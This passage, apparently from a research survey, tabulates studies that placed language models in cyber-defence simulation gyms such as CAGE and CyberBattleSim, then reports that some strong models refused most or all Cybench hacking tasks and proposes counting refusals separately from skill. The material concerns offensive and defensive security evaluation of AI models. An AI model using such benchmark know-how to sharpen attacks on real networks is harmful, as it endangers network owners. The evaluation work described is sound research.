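| Rigaki and colleagues, 2023 | NetSecGame, CyberBattleSim | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| Yan and colleagues, 2024 | CAGE 1 | GPT-3.5 | 2022 |
| Castro and colleagues, 2025 | CAGE 4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 | January 2025 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | CyberBattleSim | Llama 3 models, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, o1-preview, o3, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 |
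| Lukáš and colleagues, 2026 | NetSecGame | gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 |
| Bogdanov and colleagues, May 2026 | CAGE 2 | Grok, Llama, Devstral, Qwen, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 |
| Shaikh and colleagues, May 2026 | CAGE 4 | Qwen3, QwQ-32B, Llama, DeepSeek-R1, Foundation-Sec, DeepHat | April 2025 |
| *Trident*, August 2026 | CAGE 4, Cyberwheel | Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o | September 2024 |
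| Doppalapudi and colleagues, October 2026 | Cyberwheel | Llama 3 models, Qwen3-32B | April 2025 |
| Shaikh and colleagues, October 2026 | CAGE 4, Cyberwheel | gpt-oss, Foundation-Sec, DeepHat | August 2025 |

No published game in any of these gyms seems to have included one of the strongest models of 2026. The nearest case is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a light 2026 model, which Martinez and colleagues used to advise a defender during training, not as a player.

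Stronger models have taken other security tests, but some refused most or all of the tasks, which could make them hard to use as attackers. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports results on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1 per cent of them, at $1.16 per solved puzzle. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4 per cent because it refused 90.6 per cent of the attempts, and Claude Fable 5 refused all 117. A success rate of zero can therefore reflect a provider's safety rules rather than a lack of skill, so a gym experiment with these models would have to count refusals separately.

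Models should refuse less often when defending a network, and starting with CAGE 2 would take relatively few tokens. Bogdanov and colleagues' three-agent version used about 97,000 tokens per game, so their usual 50 games would take roughly 5 million.
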